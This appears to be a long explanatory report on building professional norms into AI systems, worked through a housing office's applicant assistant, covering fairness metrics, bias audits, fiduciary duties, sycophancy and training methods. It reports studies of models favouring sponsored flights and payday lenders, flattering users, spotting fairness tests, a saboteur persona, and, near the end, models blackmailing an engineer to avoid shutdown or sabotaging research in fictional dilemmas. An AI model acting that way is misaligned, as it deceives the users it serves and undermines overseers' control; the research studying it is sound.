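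In *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, Asscher and Musolesi (2026) report that scholars disagree about whether professional or general ethics should prevail when the two conflict. Andrew Chesterman, writing on translation, puts professional ethics below general ethics because a profession concerns only part of society. Benjamin Freedman, writing on medicine, observed that professional morality gives professional values a higher place. Others argue that the two should not differ, since both ought to rest on the same moral concerns.

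Whichever view is right, an operator has good reason to start with a profession's existing norms. In *Technology as uncharted territory*, Mussgnug (2025) argues that these norms often preserve lessons from past failures, which developers lose when they treat AI as if no existing norms applied to it. For example, companies have offered chatbots as comparable to therapy while sharing users' data for targeted marketing, which therapists may not do. In international development, researchers have trained models to estimate poverty from satellite and phone data, often without the validation that poverty researchers expect, and some of these models underestimate extreme poverty. A housing office that let a model infer need from a postcode would run a similar risk.

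Mussgnug presumes that established norms apply unless there is good reason to depart from them. He follows the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who would allow a departure when the new practice better serves the setting's own purposes. Allowing departures matters because codes become outdated. According to *the ethics of medical translation*, the code of conduct of the ITI, a British translators' institute, does not mention AI, although translators lose control of any patient records they paste into an online tool. New abilities can also create new duties. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) suggests that if AI systems become better than doctors at diagnosis, failing to use them might come to count as negligence.

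### Finding the ethic a model already has

A language model brings norms of its own to a job, because its training text includes professional codes, debates about them and examples of the work. Asscher and Musolesi describe its conduct in a professional task along four dimensions:

- *Professional ethics.* Each profession has several. Legal ethics, for instance, includes loyalty to the client and fidelity to the rule of law, which can conflict.
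- *General ethics.* This is also plural, and its versions differ in which values come first.
- *The situation.* The profession determines which facts matter. A parent's medical history is relevant to a doctor but seldom to a translator.
- *The relationship between professional and general ethics.* Either may always override the other, or the two may reach a compromise.

Asscher and Musolesi use John Rawls's idea of *reflective equilibrium* to explain the compromise. In this kind of reasoning, a person adjusts principles and judgements about particular cases against each other until they fit. Asscher and Musolesi compare this with training, which repeatedly adjusts a model to balance competing goals. They warn that the likeness is limited because training has a fixed objective, whereas a person seeking equilibrium may revise the principles themselves. The balance in a finished model may therefore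 be one that nobody considered and endorsed.

To find that balance, they propose testing a model on a series of scenarios that are nearly identical. A tester might have a client tell an AI legal adviser about a threat to someone else, make the threat slightly more serious each time, and note when the model breaks the confidence. The housing office could do the same with things an applicant might tell the assistant privately:

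1. Her brother sometimes sleeps on the sofa.
2. Her income has risen since she applied.
3. She has already accepted another flat.
4. The doctor's letter in her file is forged.

A model that alerts the caseworker at step 2 gives more weight to fairness towards the other households, while one that waits until step 4 gives more weight to confidentiality. A tester who tried only the forged letter would see no difference between the two models. Each step also needs to be tested in several wordings, given how much rewording alone changed the decisions of the models that Libert and colleagues tested.

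The tester can then measure how far a model is from a benchmark. Asscher and Musolesi suggest the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the possible actions, where *p* is an action's probability under the benchmark and *q* is its probability under the model. Suppose 90% of experienced caseworkers would report the applicant who has accepted another flat. A model that reports her in 60% of runs has a divergence of 0.23, and one that does so in 20% of runs has a divergence of 1.15. The divergence measures distance from the caseworkers' view, which may be wrong. Asscher and Musolesi stress that the choice of benchmark is subjective.

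They propose this method but report no results from it. In the related project *ETHICA-MT* (2026), Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues built a dataset for studying which ethical approach language models use by default when they translate, and whether they can follow a different one on request.

Disagreement within a profession makes benchmarks harder to set. BMJ's *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics* (2026) describes a test in which the test-taker picks the best and worst of several responses to a scenario. For one scenario about confidentiality, four professors agreed on the best response but gave three different answers for the worst, so the test's author dropped the scenario. Dropping such cases makes scoring fair but also removes those where an operator most needs to make a decision. An office that finds its caseworkers split should choose a rule and record that the rule was a choice.

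### Norms from types of relationship

Many jobs given to AI systems, such as companion or life coach, have no professional code to start from. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting from the type of relationship instead. In its model, relationships can serve four functions: *care* (helping according to need without expecting repayment), *transaction* (fair exchange), *hierarchy* (one party having authority), and *mating*. People expect each type of relationship to serve some of these functions and to avoid others. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which Americans expected strong care between siblings and little transaction or hierarchy. Between boss and employee, they expected less care and more of the other two. These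 expectations predicted people's judgments of particular acts better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

The same reply can be right in one role and wrong in another. Earp and colleagues imagine a user who tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed. The chatbot declines to discuss personal matters and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This could be a sensible boundary for a maths tutor, but it would look like a fault in a mental health screener.

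The model describes what people expect but, as Earp and colleagues acknowledge, does not show that those expectations are right. It may also apply poorly to AI systems. If an AI system has no needs, as is usually assumed, nobody can care for it or repay it. The company behind it is also a third party to every conversation. Reinecke and colleagues think some relationships, such as parent and sibling, currently have no plausible AI counterpart. For the others, they propose asking people how far an AI system in a given role should serve each function, then checking whether the answers predict how a second group judges the system's behaviour.

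The housing assistant has no exact human counterpart, because it advises hundreds of people who are competing for the same flats. A lawyer may not represent clients with opposing interests. A housing officer does advise competing applicants, but only a few a day, while the assistant can talk to all of them, so any difference in what it tells them can affect the whole list. In such cases, an operator can borrow a norm from the nearest human role and check that the reason for it still applies. The lawyer's rule exists because one person cannot be loyal to both sides. For the assistant, that reason instead supports a rule of offering every household the same help.

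### The housing office's list

The office can now write down what the assistant owes and to whom. It should start from the law, its published rules and its caseworkers' practice, including standards that nobody has written down. The first step is to list the parties, the duties towards each and the permitted exceptions:

| Party | What the assistant owes them | Permitted exceptions |
|---|---|---|
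| Applicant in a conversation | Honest advice in her interest, including schemes she did not ask about; confidentiality | It alerts a caseworker if someone is in danger or she admits to a false claim, and tells her beforehand that it will |
| Every household on the list | The same rules and the same requests for evidence, online or on paper | A caseworker may move a household up in an emergency, with written reasons |
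| Caseworker | A draft ranking with the facts behind each place, and a warning where a file is unclear | None |
| The office (operator) | Obedience to its instructions | It refuses to mislead applicants |
| The developer | Reports of faults | It leaves out applicants' details |

Each exception should include the purpose of the rule it limits. The care robot that could not reach its supervisor lacked this information, so it could not tell whether the rule still applied.

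The next step is to rank the duties for cases where they conflict. The law limits all of them. Within those limits, the office might put safety first, then honesty, equal treatment of households, the interests of the applicant in the conversation, and finally its own day-to-day instructions. Those instructions come last because the list already contains the office's considered decisions, which a hurried message to the assistant should not overturn. Under this order, the assistant refuses to write the exaggerated letter and mentions the transfer scheme despite the instruction.

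The mother whose son has asthma is a harder case because equal treatment outranks her interests. But not telling her about the doctor's letter would leave her worse off without helping the families who never asked. It is better for the assistant to tell her, and for the office to ask every household about medical conditions before any such letter counts towards the ranking. If her son cannot wait that long, a caseworker can use the emergency exception.

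Finally, the office has to say who may change the list. It could allow only the council's housing committee to make changes, after hearing from applicants and caseworkers. Caseworkers could propose changes, but neither a developer's software update nor the assistant's conversations should alter the list. The committee should review it every year and whenever the assistant gains a new ability. For example, once the assistant can search every file for signs of unclaimed medical need, the office will find it harder to justify not doing so.

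If every duty on an office's list is owed to someone who uses the system or pays for it, that suggests the office has done this work badly. The man at place 212 does neither, so a list drawn up from user complaints and management's wishes would probably leave him out. Another bad sign is a list that never rules anything out. An assessor can check this by taking ten old cases that caseworkers argued over and asking which of the proposed decisions the list would have forbidden. If it would have allowed them all, the office has written down values such as fairness and respect but has not yet worked out the norms.

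## Making fairness and respect for users' interests checkable

Under the housing office's list of duties, the assistant must apply the same rules to every household and give each applicant honest advice in her interest. To pass or fail a system on these duties, an assessor needs a measurement and a limit for each one. Choosing the measurement takes judgement, because fairness has several measurable meanings that can conflict.

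Fairness and respect for users' interests also need separate checks. Seymour, Binns and colleagues (2022), in *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems*, point out that a system can be fair and still exploit, coerce or inconvenience people. For example, an assistant that gave all nine hundred households equally bad advice would treat them alike but fail to serve their interests.

### Three meanings of fairness

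Suppose the assistant marks some households as urgent, and caseworkers consider those households first. Fairness could then mean any of the following:

- *Like treatment of like cases.* Two households with the same relevant facts get the same result, whoever they are and whenever the assistant looks at their files.
- *Equal error rates.* The assistant overlooks the same share of urgent households in every group, and wrongly marks the same share of the others.
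- *Equal meaning of a score.* When the assistant marks a household as urgent, the mark is correct equally often in every group.

To measure errors, the office also needs to find out which households really were urgent. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes models, from work with Allegheny County in the United States, that predict which tenants will need homelessness services within twelve months, so that the county can prioritize them for help with rent. The county can later check whether a tenant needed those services. But if a family gets a flat and so never becomes homeless, a correct decision to help them looks like a mistake. The housing office could instead have a panel of caseworkers judge a sample of files without seeing the assistant's marks, although the panel may share the blind spots of the office's past decisions.

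### Consistency between cases and between runs

Treating like cases alike is the easiest of the three to check, because nobody has to agree on who is truly in need. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested it on real records from homelessness services in St. Louis, covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. Each of two language models compared households in pairs and picked the one in greater need, and an algorithm combined the answers into a ranking. The researchers did this twice with each model and compared the two rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. For rankings based on the official questionnaire scores, with ties broken at random, they were above 0.98.

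The models were small and ran on the researchers' own machines, which kept the records private. Larger current models may do much better. The procedure also compared only about 40% of the possible pairs, so too few comparisons may explain some of the disagreement. In a later paper, *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) use two measurements to separate these causes.

The *coefficient of consistency* counts contradictions within one run. If a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, no ranking can respect all three judgements. Such a loop is a circular triad. The coefficient is

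ζ = 1 − *T*/*T*ₘₐₓ

where *T* is the number of circular triads and *T*ₘₐₓ is the largest number possible. Comparing every pair among thirty households takes 435 comparisons, and *T*ₘₐₓ is 1,120. A model that produced 112 loops would score 0.9, while coin flips would score about 0.09 on average.

*Kendall's τ* compares two runs by taking the share of pairs that both put in the same order and subtracting the share that they put in opposite orders. The housing office's list of nine hundred contains 404,550 pairs, so even at τ = 0.9, about 20,000 pairs would change order from one run to the next. Running the assistant once and filing the result would hide this problem without solving it, because the man at place 212 might have been at place 150 on another run.

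A good result on one measurement does not imply a good result on the other. Of the three models in the later study, Meta's Llama model had the best coefficient of consistency on all four datasets, while Alibaba's Qwen model had the most stable rankings. The office should therefore set a limit for each measurement. It could still miss a steady prejudice, because a model that always put paper applicants last could score perfectly on both.

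### Why error rates and scores conflict

The best-known dispute about the other two meanings concerns COMPAS, an American tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two findings are compatible, and that Northpointe's leads to ProPublica's when the groups reoffend at different rates.

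Her proof relates four quantities, given here in the housing office's terms:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of a group that is in urgent need.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of marked households that really are urgent.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of urgent households that the assistant fails to mark.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-urgent households that it marks as urgent.

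In a group of *N* households, *pN* are urgent, and the assistant correctly marks *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct mark there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong marks, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* non-urgent households gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that 400 households applied on paper, half of them urgent, and 500 applied online, a fifth of them urgent. In both groups PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2. Among the paper applicants, the assistant correctly marks 160 of the 200 urgent households as urgent and wrongly marks 40 of the 200 others (20%). Among the online applicants, it correctly marks 80 of the 100 urgent households and wrongly marks 20 of the 400 others (5%).

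A non-urgent household is thus four times as likely to get undeserved priority if it applied on paper. A more accurate assistant would make fewer wrong marks in both groups, but as long as PPV and FNR stay equal across the groups, the ratio remains four to one until there are no wrong marks left. The same arithmetic applies to COMPAS. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and FNR were equal across the two groups, that difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

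The office can hold two of the three figures equal across the groups, but then has to let the remaining one differ:

| Equal in both groups | What differs | Paper applicants | Online applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of marks correct; 20% of urgent households missed | Non-urgent households wrongly marked | 20% | 5% |
| 20% of urgent households missed; 10% of non-urgent households wrongly marked | Marks that are correct | 89% | 67% |
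| 80% of marks correct; 5% of non-urgent households wrongly marked | Urgent households missed | 80% | 20% |

The choice should depend on whom each error harms. A defendant can lose his freedom because of a false positive, which is why ProPublica's finding mattered so much. In the housing office, a household wrongly marked urgent benefits, and the harm falls on urgent households further down the list. Being overlooked is the worst error for an applicant, so the bottom row, where the assistant misses 160 of the 200 urgent paper applicants, is unacceptable. The harm in the middle row is less obvious, but caseworkers who noticed that a third of the online marks were wrong would start to discount the correct ones too.

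This leaves the top row, where the assistant misses the same share of urgent households in both groups and its mark means the same thing for each. An online applicant could still object that non-urgent paper applicants are wrongly marked more often. The office can reduce that unfairness by having a caseworker check all 300 marked files, 60 of which are marked wrongly, before it offers anyone a flat. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Her formula narrows the options, but the housing committee has to choose among them and record its reasons.

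She also mentions statistical parity, which requires the same share of each group to receive a mark. It can suit hiring or university admissions, but it fits a ranking by need poorly when need differs between groups.

Any limit also has to suit the number of cases. Suppose the office allows the share of urgent households missed to differ by at most five percentage points between paper and online applicants. With 200 urgent households in one group and 100 in the other, the margin of error on that difference is nearly ten points either way. The office therefore could not tell from one year's list whether the assistant is within the limit, and would have to pool several years or prepare extra test files. It would also have to examine a random sample of unmarked files to find overlooked households. If nobody asked the paper applicants about their health, their files will understate their need,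 so the assistant could look fair on every figure in the table while missing many urgent households among them.

### Paired testing

In a paired test, an assessor gives the system two files that differ only in a protected trait, such as ethnicity or sex, and compares the decisions. The files usually signal the trait through a name. Economists developed the method by sending employers fictitious job applications. In an experiment in Boston and Chicago, applications with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

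Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated this kind of experiment with fourteen language models. They wrote four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real job advertisements, 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. Each model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether to offer a phone interview.

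Only pairs with two different answers reveal a preference. GPT-3.5, the one model from 2023, chose only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain it, the researchers used McNemar's test:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*)

Here *b* and *c* are the two counts. The result is about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues consider a preference in either direction unfair.

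Two later audits found no reliable gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain and varied the patients' race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study was significant after correction. Their results were less precise for opioid prescriptions than for pain ratings, and their first study could not rule out differences of about 20 points.

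The choice of model and settings affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. The same white male patients received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings. Switching models could likewise move more households up or down the housing office's list than any bias about names would. The office should therefore repeat its tests whenever the developer updates the model or the office changes its own instructions.

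These audits suggest some further precautions:

- *Use several names for each group.* With one name per group, a model's reaction to that name looks like a reaction to the group.
- *Run identical files twice.* Young and Matthews cite a clinical system that changed its decision in 8.7% of repeat runs. A difference smaller than a system's own variation is not evidence of bias.
- *Plant a known bias.* Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to some results to confirm that their method could detect them. It recovered large ones reliably but not the smallest.
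- *Change the order.* In their rankings, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference did.
- *Check that both groups have the same files.* Their own test of new wording seemed to show a large penalty for Black names, until they noticed that those names had been on weaker applications.

If the housing assistant gave different answers about as often as GPT-3.5 did, testing 900 pairs would leave a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, which is too wide to detect most of the gaps that Gao and colleagues found. But the office can write many more test files than it has applicants.

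A system may also recognise that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models requests that placed nearly identical applications side by side, and asked what the requests were for. The models called them fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. They did so even when the applications differed only in a hobby.

A paired test finds bias only in the traits that the tester changes. System A, which relied on the doctor's letter, would pass any test that changes only the applicants' names. Comparing error rates between paper and online applicants could expose its fault, so the office needs both kinds of check.

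### What developers owe people who rely on them

Respect for users' interests is harder to measure than fairness because the office first needs a standard for what serving an applicant involves. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, takes this standard from the ethics and law of fiduciaries. Fiduciaries, such as trustees, have undertaken to use their discretion in the interest of someone who relies on them.

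Lange starts from three facts about AI assistants that people use over long periods: the developer controls how the assistant behaves and can change it at any time, users cannot check whether it works in their interest, and they rely on it more as they tell it more about themselves. The company's fiduciary duty comes from an *undertaking* to act in the user's interest, not from these facts alone, since employers also have discretion over matters central to their employees' welfare without being their fiduciaries. A company gives this undertaking, even without a written promise, by designing an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for the user, because that design invites her to rely on it.

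Four duties follow. The checks in the table apply them to the housing assistant:

| Duty | What it requires | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not putting one's own interests, or a third party's, ahead of the user's | Applicants hear about the same schemes whether or not an instruction to save staff time is in force |
| Care | Making informed decisions, and looking for harms that users cannot see themselves | Each quarter, staff compare a sample of the advice with what happened to the applicants |
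| Good faith | Using one's authority only for purposes that the user could reasonably expect | Every change to the assistant has a recorded reason, which an outside reviewer can read |
| Candour | Telling the user what she needs to know to protect her interests | Before an applicant describes her circumstances, the assistant tells her who will see them |

On Lange's account, a developer can breach loyalty without harming anyone. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a business she profits from does wrong even if the investment succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgement made under such a conflict. Good results for applicants therefore do not prove loyalty, and an assessor also has to look at who decides how the assistant behaves and what they gain from it.

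A fiduciary with a conflict of interest must eliminate it if possible. If she can't, she must neutralise it so that it does not affect her judgement, and if she can do neither, she must stop the activity. If the housing office pays the developer for each message, the developer earns more when applicants keep chatting. A flat fee would eliminate this conflict. If the developer refused one, it could try to neutralise the conflict by separating the staff who track usage from those who shape the advice, and by letting outsiders review its training. Lange doubts that this is always enough, because a company may train an assistant on the same engagement measures that bring in revenue, whereas a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice. If no safeguard can separate the advice from the revenue, the company must stop the activity.

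Some legal scholars object that fiduciary duties are only default contract terms, which both sides would have agreed to if they had bargained. If so, a company could remove them in its terms of service. Lange does not try to settle this dispute, but notes that fiduciary law typically upholds an undertaking even when a contract disclaims it. The contract view may also support much the same duties here, since few applicants would knowingly agree to advice that served someone else.

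A company also has obligations to its shareholders, which can conflict with loyalty to its users. Lange replies that a loyal company can make a profit, provided it does not put its own interests above those of its users. This works well when a company earns money by giving good advice. When its income depends on keeping people engaged, loyalty could require it to give up its main business, and few companies would do that unless a law made them. Lange presents the duties as a complement to regulation. The housing office has no shareholders, but its budget can create the same conflict, as it did over the transfer scheme.

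The duties also bind the developer rather than the machine, since a company can answer for a breach in a way that software cannot. They still bear on whether the assistant is fit for its role, because its behaviour is part of the evidence that the developer has met them. Where one company builds a system and another organisation deploys it, each is responsible for what it controls. The developer would answer for training and updates, and the housing office for its own instructions.

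Lange leaves open how the argument applies when people have no real choice about using a system. Applicants cannot switch to another housing office, and many will use the assistant only once or twice. The office still has good reason to adopt the four duties as its own standard, because applicants rely on advice it invited them to seek and are less able than ordinary customers to go elsewhere.

### Flattery and paid recommendations

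*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them too much. It can arise without any commercial motive, because training rewards answers that people like. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model tested gave people more considerations for their view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. In the housing office, a model might tell an applicant who is sure she will get a flat soon that she is right to wait, and she might then turn down a private flat.

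A paired test works here too. The tester keeps the facts of the case the same and changes only what the applicant believes about her chances. The assistant may adjust its tone, but its estimate and advice should not change.

Flattery also varies in severity. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of Google's Gemini models, found that knowing only whether a model complied or refused left 71% of the variation in the severity of sycophancy unexplained. Requests for personal validation drew much more sycophancy than unethical proposals, with average scores of 3.27 and 1.72, so a tester who tried only unethical proposals would miss most of the problem. A simple instruction to the model cut the overall average from 2.21 to 1.16. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a graded measure that both people and language models can apply. The housing office could have a model score every conversation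 and ask caseworkers to check a sample.

Commercial pressure can bias advice further. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as assistants for a flight-booking company. The instructions encouraged but did not require each model to favour certain airlines. The model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Rates ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well-off and 49% of those who seemed poorer.

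In a further experiment, a user in financial distress asked for help, and the instructions promoted payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment with two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Both promoted the lenders in all 100 of their trials, and ten open models did so in 96% of trials.

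Maier and colleagues also found a remedy for the flight problem. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. This protects only users who know to ask, but an operator could have its assistant start with such a table every time. The researchers tested only requests that came from the user.

Disclosure offers less protection than it seems to. *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites research in which users often failed to recognise advertisements in chatbot answers, even when the answers disclosed them. Companies' usual checks are not much help either. *TourMart* (2026) points out that the standard commercial experiment measures whether a customer booked, not whether the customer got a better match or was steered towards an option that paid a higher commission. Likewise, the housing office would learn little about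 the quality of its advice from the number of applicants who finished the form.

The office needs to test the advice itself. Suppose a letting agency pays the office for each applicant the assistant refers. A tester could send the assistant 200 enquiries for which caseworkers have already picked the most suitable home, then repeat them with any mention of the payment removed from the assistant's instructions. The assistant should recommend the agency equally often in both rounds, and should disclose the payment whenever it mentions the agency. If the assistant fails the test, the simplest fix is to end the payments.

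The tester should also read some of the transcripts. Maier and colleagues used a second model to judge the answers in their first attempt at the flight experiment, but gave it too little room to reply. It labelled every answer "unclear", and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when the original study implied about 65%. An office that made the same mistake would have passed an assistant that was steering its users.

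### When loyalty and fairness collide

An adviser's loyalty to the applicant in front of it conflicts with a fair ranker's duty to favour nobody. This conflict was central to the case of the mother whose son has asthma. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work, but the office has to decide how to handle them.

One solution is to *rank the duties*, as the office did when it put equal treatment above the interests of the applicant in the conversation. A single assistant then keeps both jobs and follows that order whenever they conflict. This is easy to set up and covers conflicts that nobody foresaw. But an applicant cannot tell whether the assistant held something back for the sake of the list, and an assessor would have to verify that it applies the order correctly in thousands of different conversations.

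The other solution is to use two systems, one that advises applicants without seeing the ranking and one that drafts the ranking from the files without seeing the conversations. The adviser can then be loyal to each applicant within the limits of honesty, and the ranker cannot favour people for being charming or persistent in conversation. An assessor can check much of this from access records, which is easier than judging how a single system weighed two duties. Separation also protects confidences, although the adviser still needs a way to alert a caseworker when someone is in danger.

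Even when the two systems are separate, the advice affects the ranking, because applicants act on it by sending documents that the ranker reads. Suppose good advice cuts the share of urgent online applicants the assistant misses from 20% to 5%, while the share for paper applicants stays at 20%. Neither system has broken a rule, but an urgent household that applied on paper is now four times as likely to be overlooked as one that applied online.

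The office therefore still has to ask every household the same questions before it ranks anyone. To check whether that is enough, it can compare the share of urgent households missed between those who used the adviser and those who didn't. If the difference persists, the office has not neutralised the conflict and should stop using the ranker until it has.

Separation is the better basis for the housing office because the people harmed by a biased ranking never see the conversations that caused it. The office still needs the order of duties for cases that separation cannot settle, such as when an applicant admits to the adviser that her doctor's letter is forged.

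## Building norms into a system by training

The housing office now has a list of duties and a check for each, but it still needs an assistant that follows them. The developer does most of that work. After a model's initial training on text (pretraining), the developer trains it further on examples and ratings of good behaviour (post-training). The office normally receives the finished model. It can add written instructions and limit what the assistant may open or send, but the developer's training largely determines how the assistant behaves in cases those instructions do not cover.

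A developer can train towards specific rules, a few general principles, a long statement of values with the reasons behind them, or a stable character. Most real systems combine several of these.

### Specific rules and general principles

A specific rule, such as "never give an applicant another household's address", is easy to check, and applicants can easily predict how the system will apply it. If the rule causes trouble, the developer can change it without changing the others. Specific rules work badly in cases that nobody foresaw, as the care robot's permission rule did when the connection failed. A principle such as "treat applicants fairly" covers those cases, but leaves open what fairness requires.

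An early experiment at the AI company Anthropic compared the two. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, used a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which a model takes the raters' place and judges answers against a short list of written principles called a constitution. The method has four steps:

1. Researchers collect questions designed to bring out a fault, such as a stated desire for power.
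2. A model writes two answers to each question.
3. Another model reads the question, both answers and one principle, and gives a probability that each answer is the better one.
4. As with human feedback, the researchers train a *preference model* on these judgements, and then train the assistant to produce answers that it scores highly.

Suppose that at step 3 the model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.2. Rescaled to add up to one, A's share is *p* = 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. In the usual form of this training, the preference model learns scores for which

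1/(1 + e^(−*d*)) = *p*

where *d* is A's score minus B's. Here *d* = ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, so the assistant learns to prefer answers like A. If the principle were so vague that the model split its probability evenly, *d* would be zero and the comparison would teach the assistant nothing. If the model read the principle confidently but wrongly, the assistant would learn the wrong reading.

For the specific version, Kundu and colleagues wrote four principles for each of five faults, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. The general version was a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". In their largest models, the general principle worked almost as well against the five faults as the specific ones. It also detected ordinary harmful answers better than a preference model trained on human feedback. Smaller models benefited less from a single principle,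 and specific principles gave finer control over particular harms. The tests of the five faults covered only what models say they want, which may differ from what they do.

Kundu and colleagues also warn that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that the model fills in the meaning of a phrase like "good for humanity" from its training data, and may favour whichever perspectives are most common there. Developers may not notice this until people are using the system. The office has chosen to rank people by need, but an assistant trained only to "be fair" might put whoever has waited longest first, because so much writing about fairness concerns queues.

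### Long statements of values and reasons

Developers now train on much longer documents. Anthropic replaced its first constitution, which Lazar calls eclectic and a bit silly, with a long account of the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, sets out how its models should behave. *How we measure alignment* lists failure to follow Model Spec principles among the faults OpenAI tests for, along with misleading users and exceeding permissions.

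The main argument for a long document is that it has room to explain its rules. A system that has learned why a rule exists has some basis for judging whether it still applies when circumstances change. Lazar considers Anthropic's approach closer to open-ended moral reasoning and OpenAI's more legalistic. While researching how people get around unjust or absurd rules, he asked both companies' models for help. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, refused flatly, while Claude was reluctant but explained why and became more willing to help after he answered its objections. This is one researcher's experience with models that both companies have since replaced.

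Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, criticise both documents as "values-as-text". They argue that plain text does not separate lasting values from slogans or passing preferences, and lacks the structure needed to reason from it reliably, so developers have to keep patching the text as vague principles fail in new settings. One of their examples is an automated moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. Edelman and colleagues would instead use structured models that record what a value is for and how it relates to other values, though they concede this work is still mostly theoretical.

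An operator cannot buy such a model today, but it can take the criticism into account when it writes instructions. The housing office's list already gives the purpose of each rule and says which duty comes first when two conflict, and the assistant's instructions should include both. The office should also find out how the developer's document treats operator instructions that work against a user's interests, as the office's instruction to keep quiet about the transfer scheme did. It then needs to test the assistant on this point, because the document describes the developer's aims and the assistant may behave differently.

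### Training for a stable character

No document can cover every conversation, so some developers try to give a model a consistent character, hoping it will keep to that character in unfamiliar situations. According to Lazar, the theory is that after pretraining a model can write as any of billions of personas, and that post-training makes one of them dominant.

Companies have published few details of how they train norms into their models. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first open version of such training in *Open Character Training* (2025) and applied it to three small models and eleven personas. For each persona, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model then answered a set of prompts in that persona, while the small model answered the same prompts without one. Training made the small model more likely to answer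 as the larger model had. Finally, the small model wrote 10,000 descriptions of its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those too.

To measure the effect, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits, drawn from a list of about 150, without saying which it had picked. A judge model then identified the trait from the reply. From 25,000 replies, they worked out which traits each model preferred. The average correlation between the three models' preferences rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, so models that started out quite different ended up with very similar characters. The trained characters also resisted hostile prompts better than characters set by instructions alone, which is a concern for the housing office because it has to rely mainly on instructions.

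The larger model that taught the personas also judged the results, and may have been quick to recognise traits it had taught. Training changed the manner of the answers more than their content. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the small model still declined in every persona shown, only in a different tone. One of the eleven personas was a saboteur that hid harmful suggestions in helpful-sounding advice, so the method can also produce a consistently bad character.

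The wording of a persona also affects how it treats people. The "loving" persona was gentle and validated feelings, while the "flourishing" persona told hard truths and was less inclined to flatter. The "flourishing" persona would be the better adviser for an applicant who is too sure of getting a flat soon.

### Which training carries over

An operator mainly needs to know whether the good behaviour these methods produce in training carries over to situations unlike the training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier experiments had put Claude and other models in fictional dilemmas where unethical behaviour would help them reach a goal, and some models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues further trained Claude Sonnet 4 in different ways, then measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in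 three such dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Further training | Amount | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
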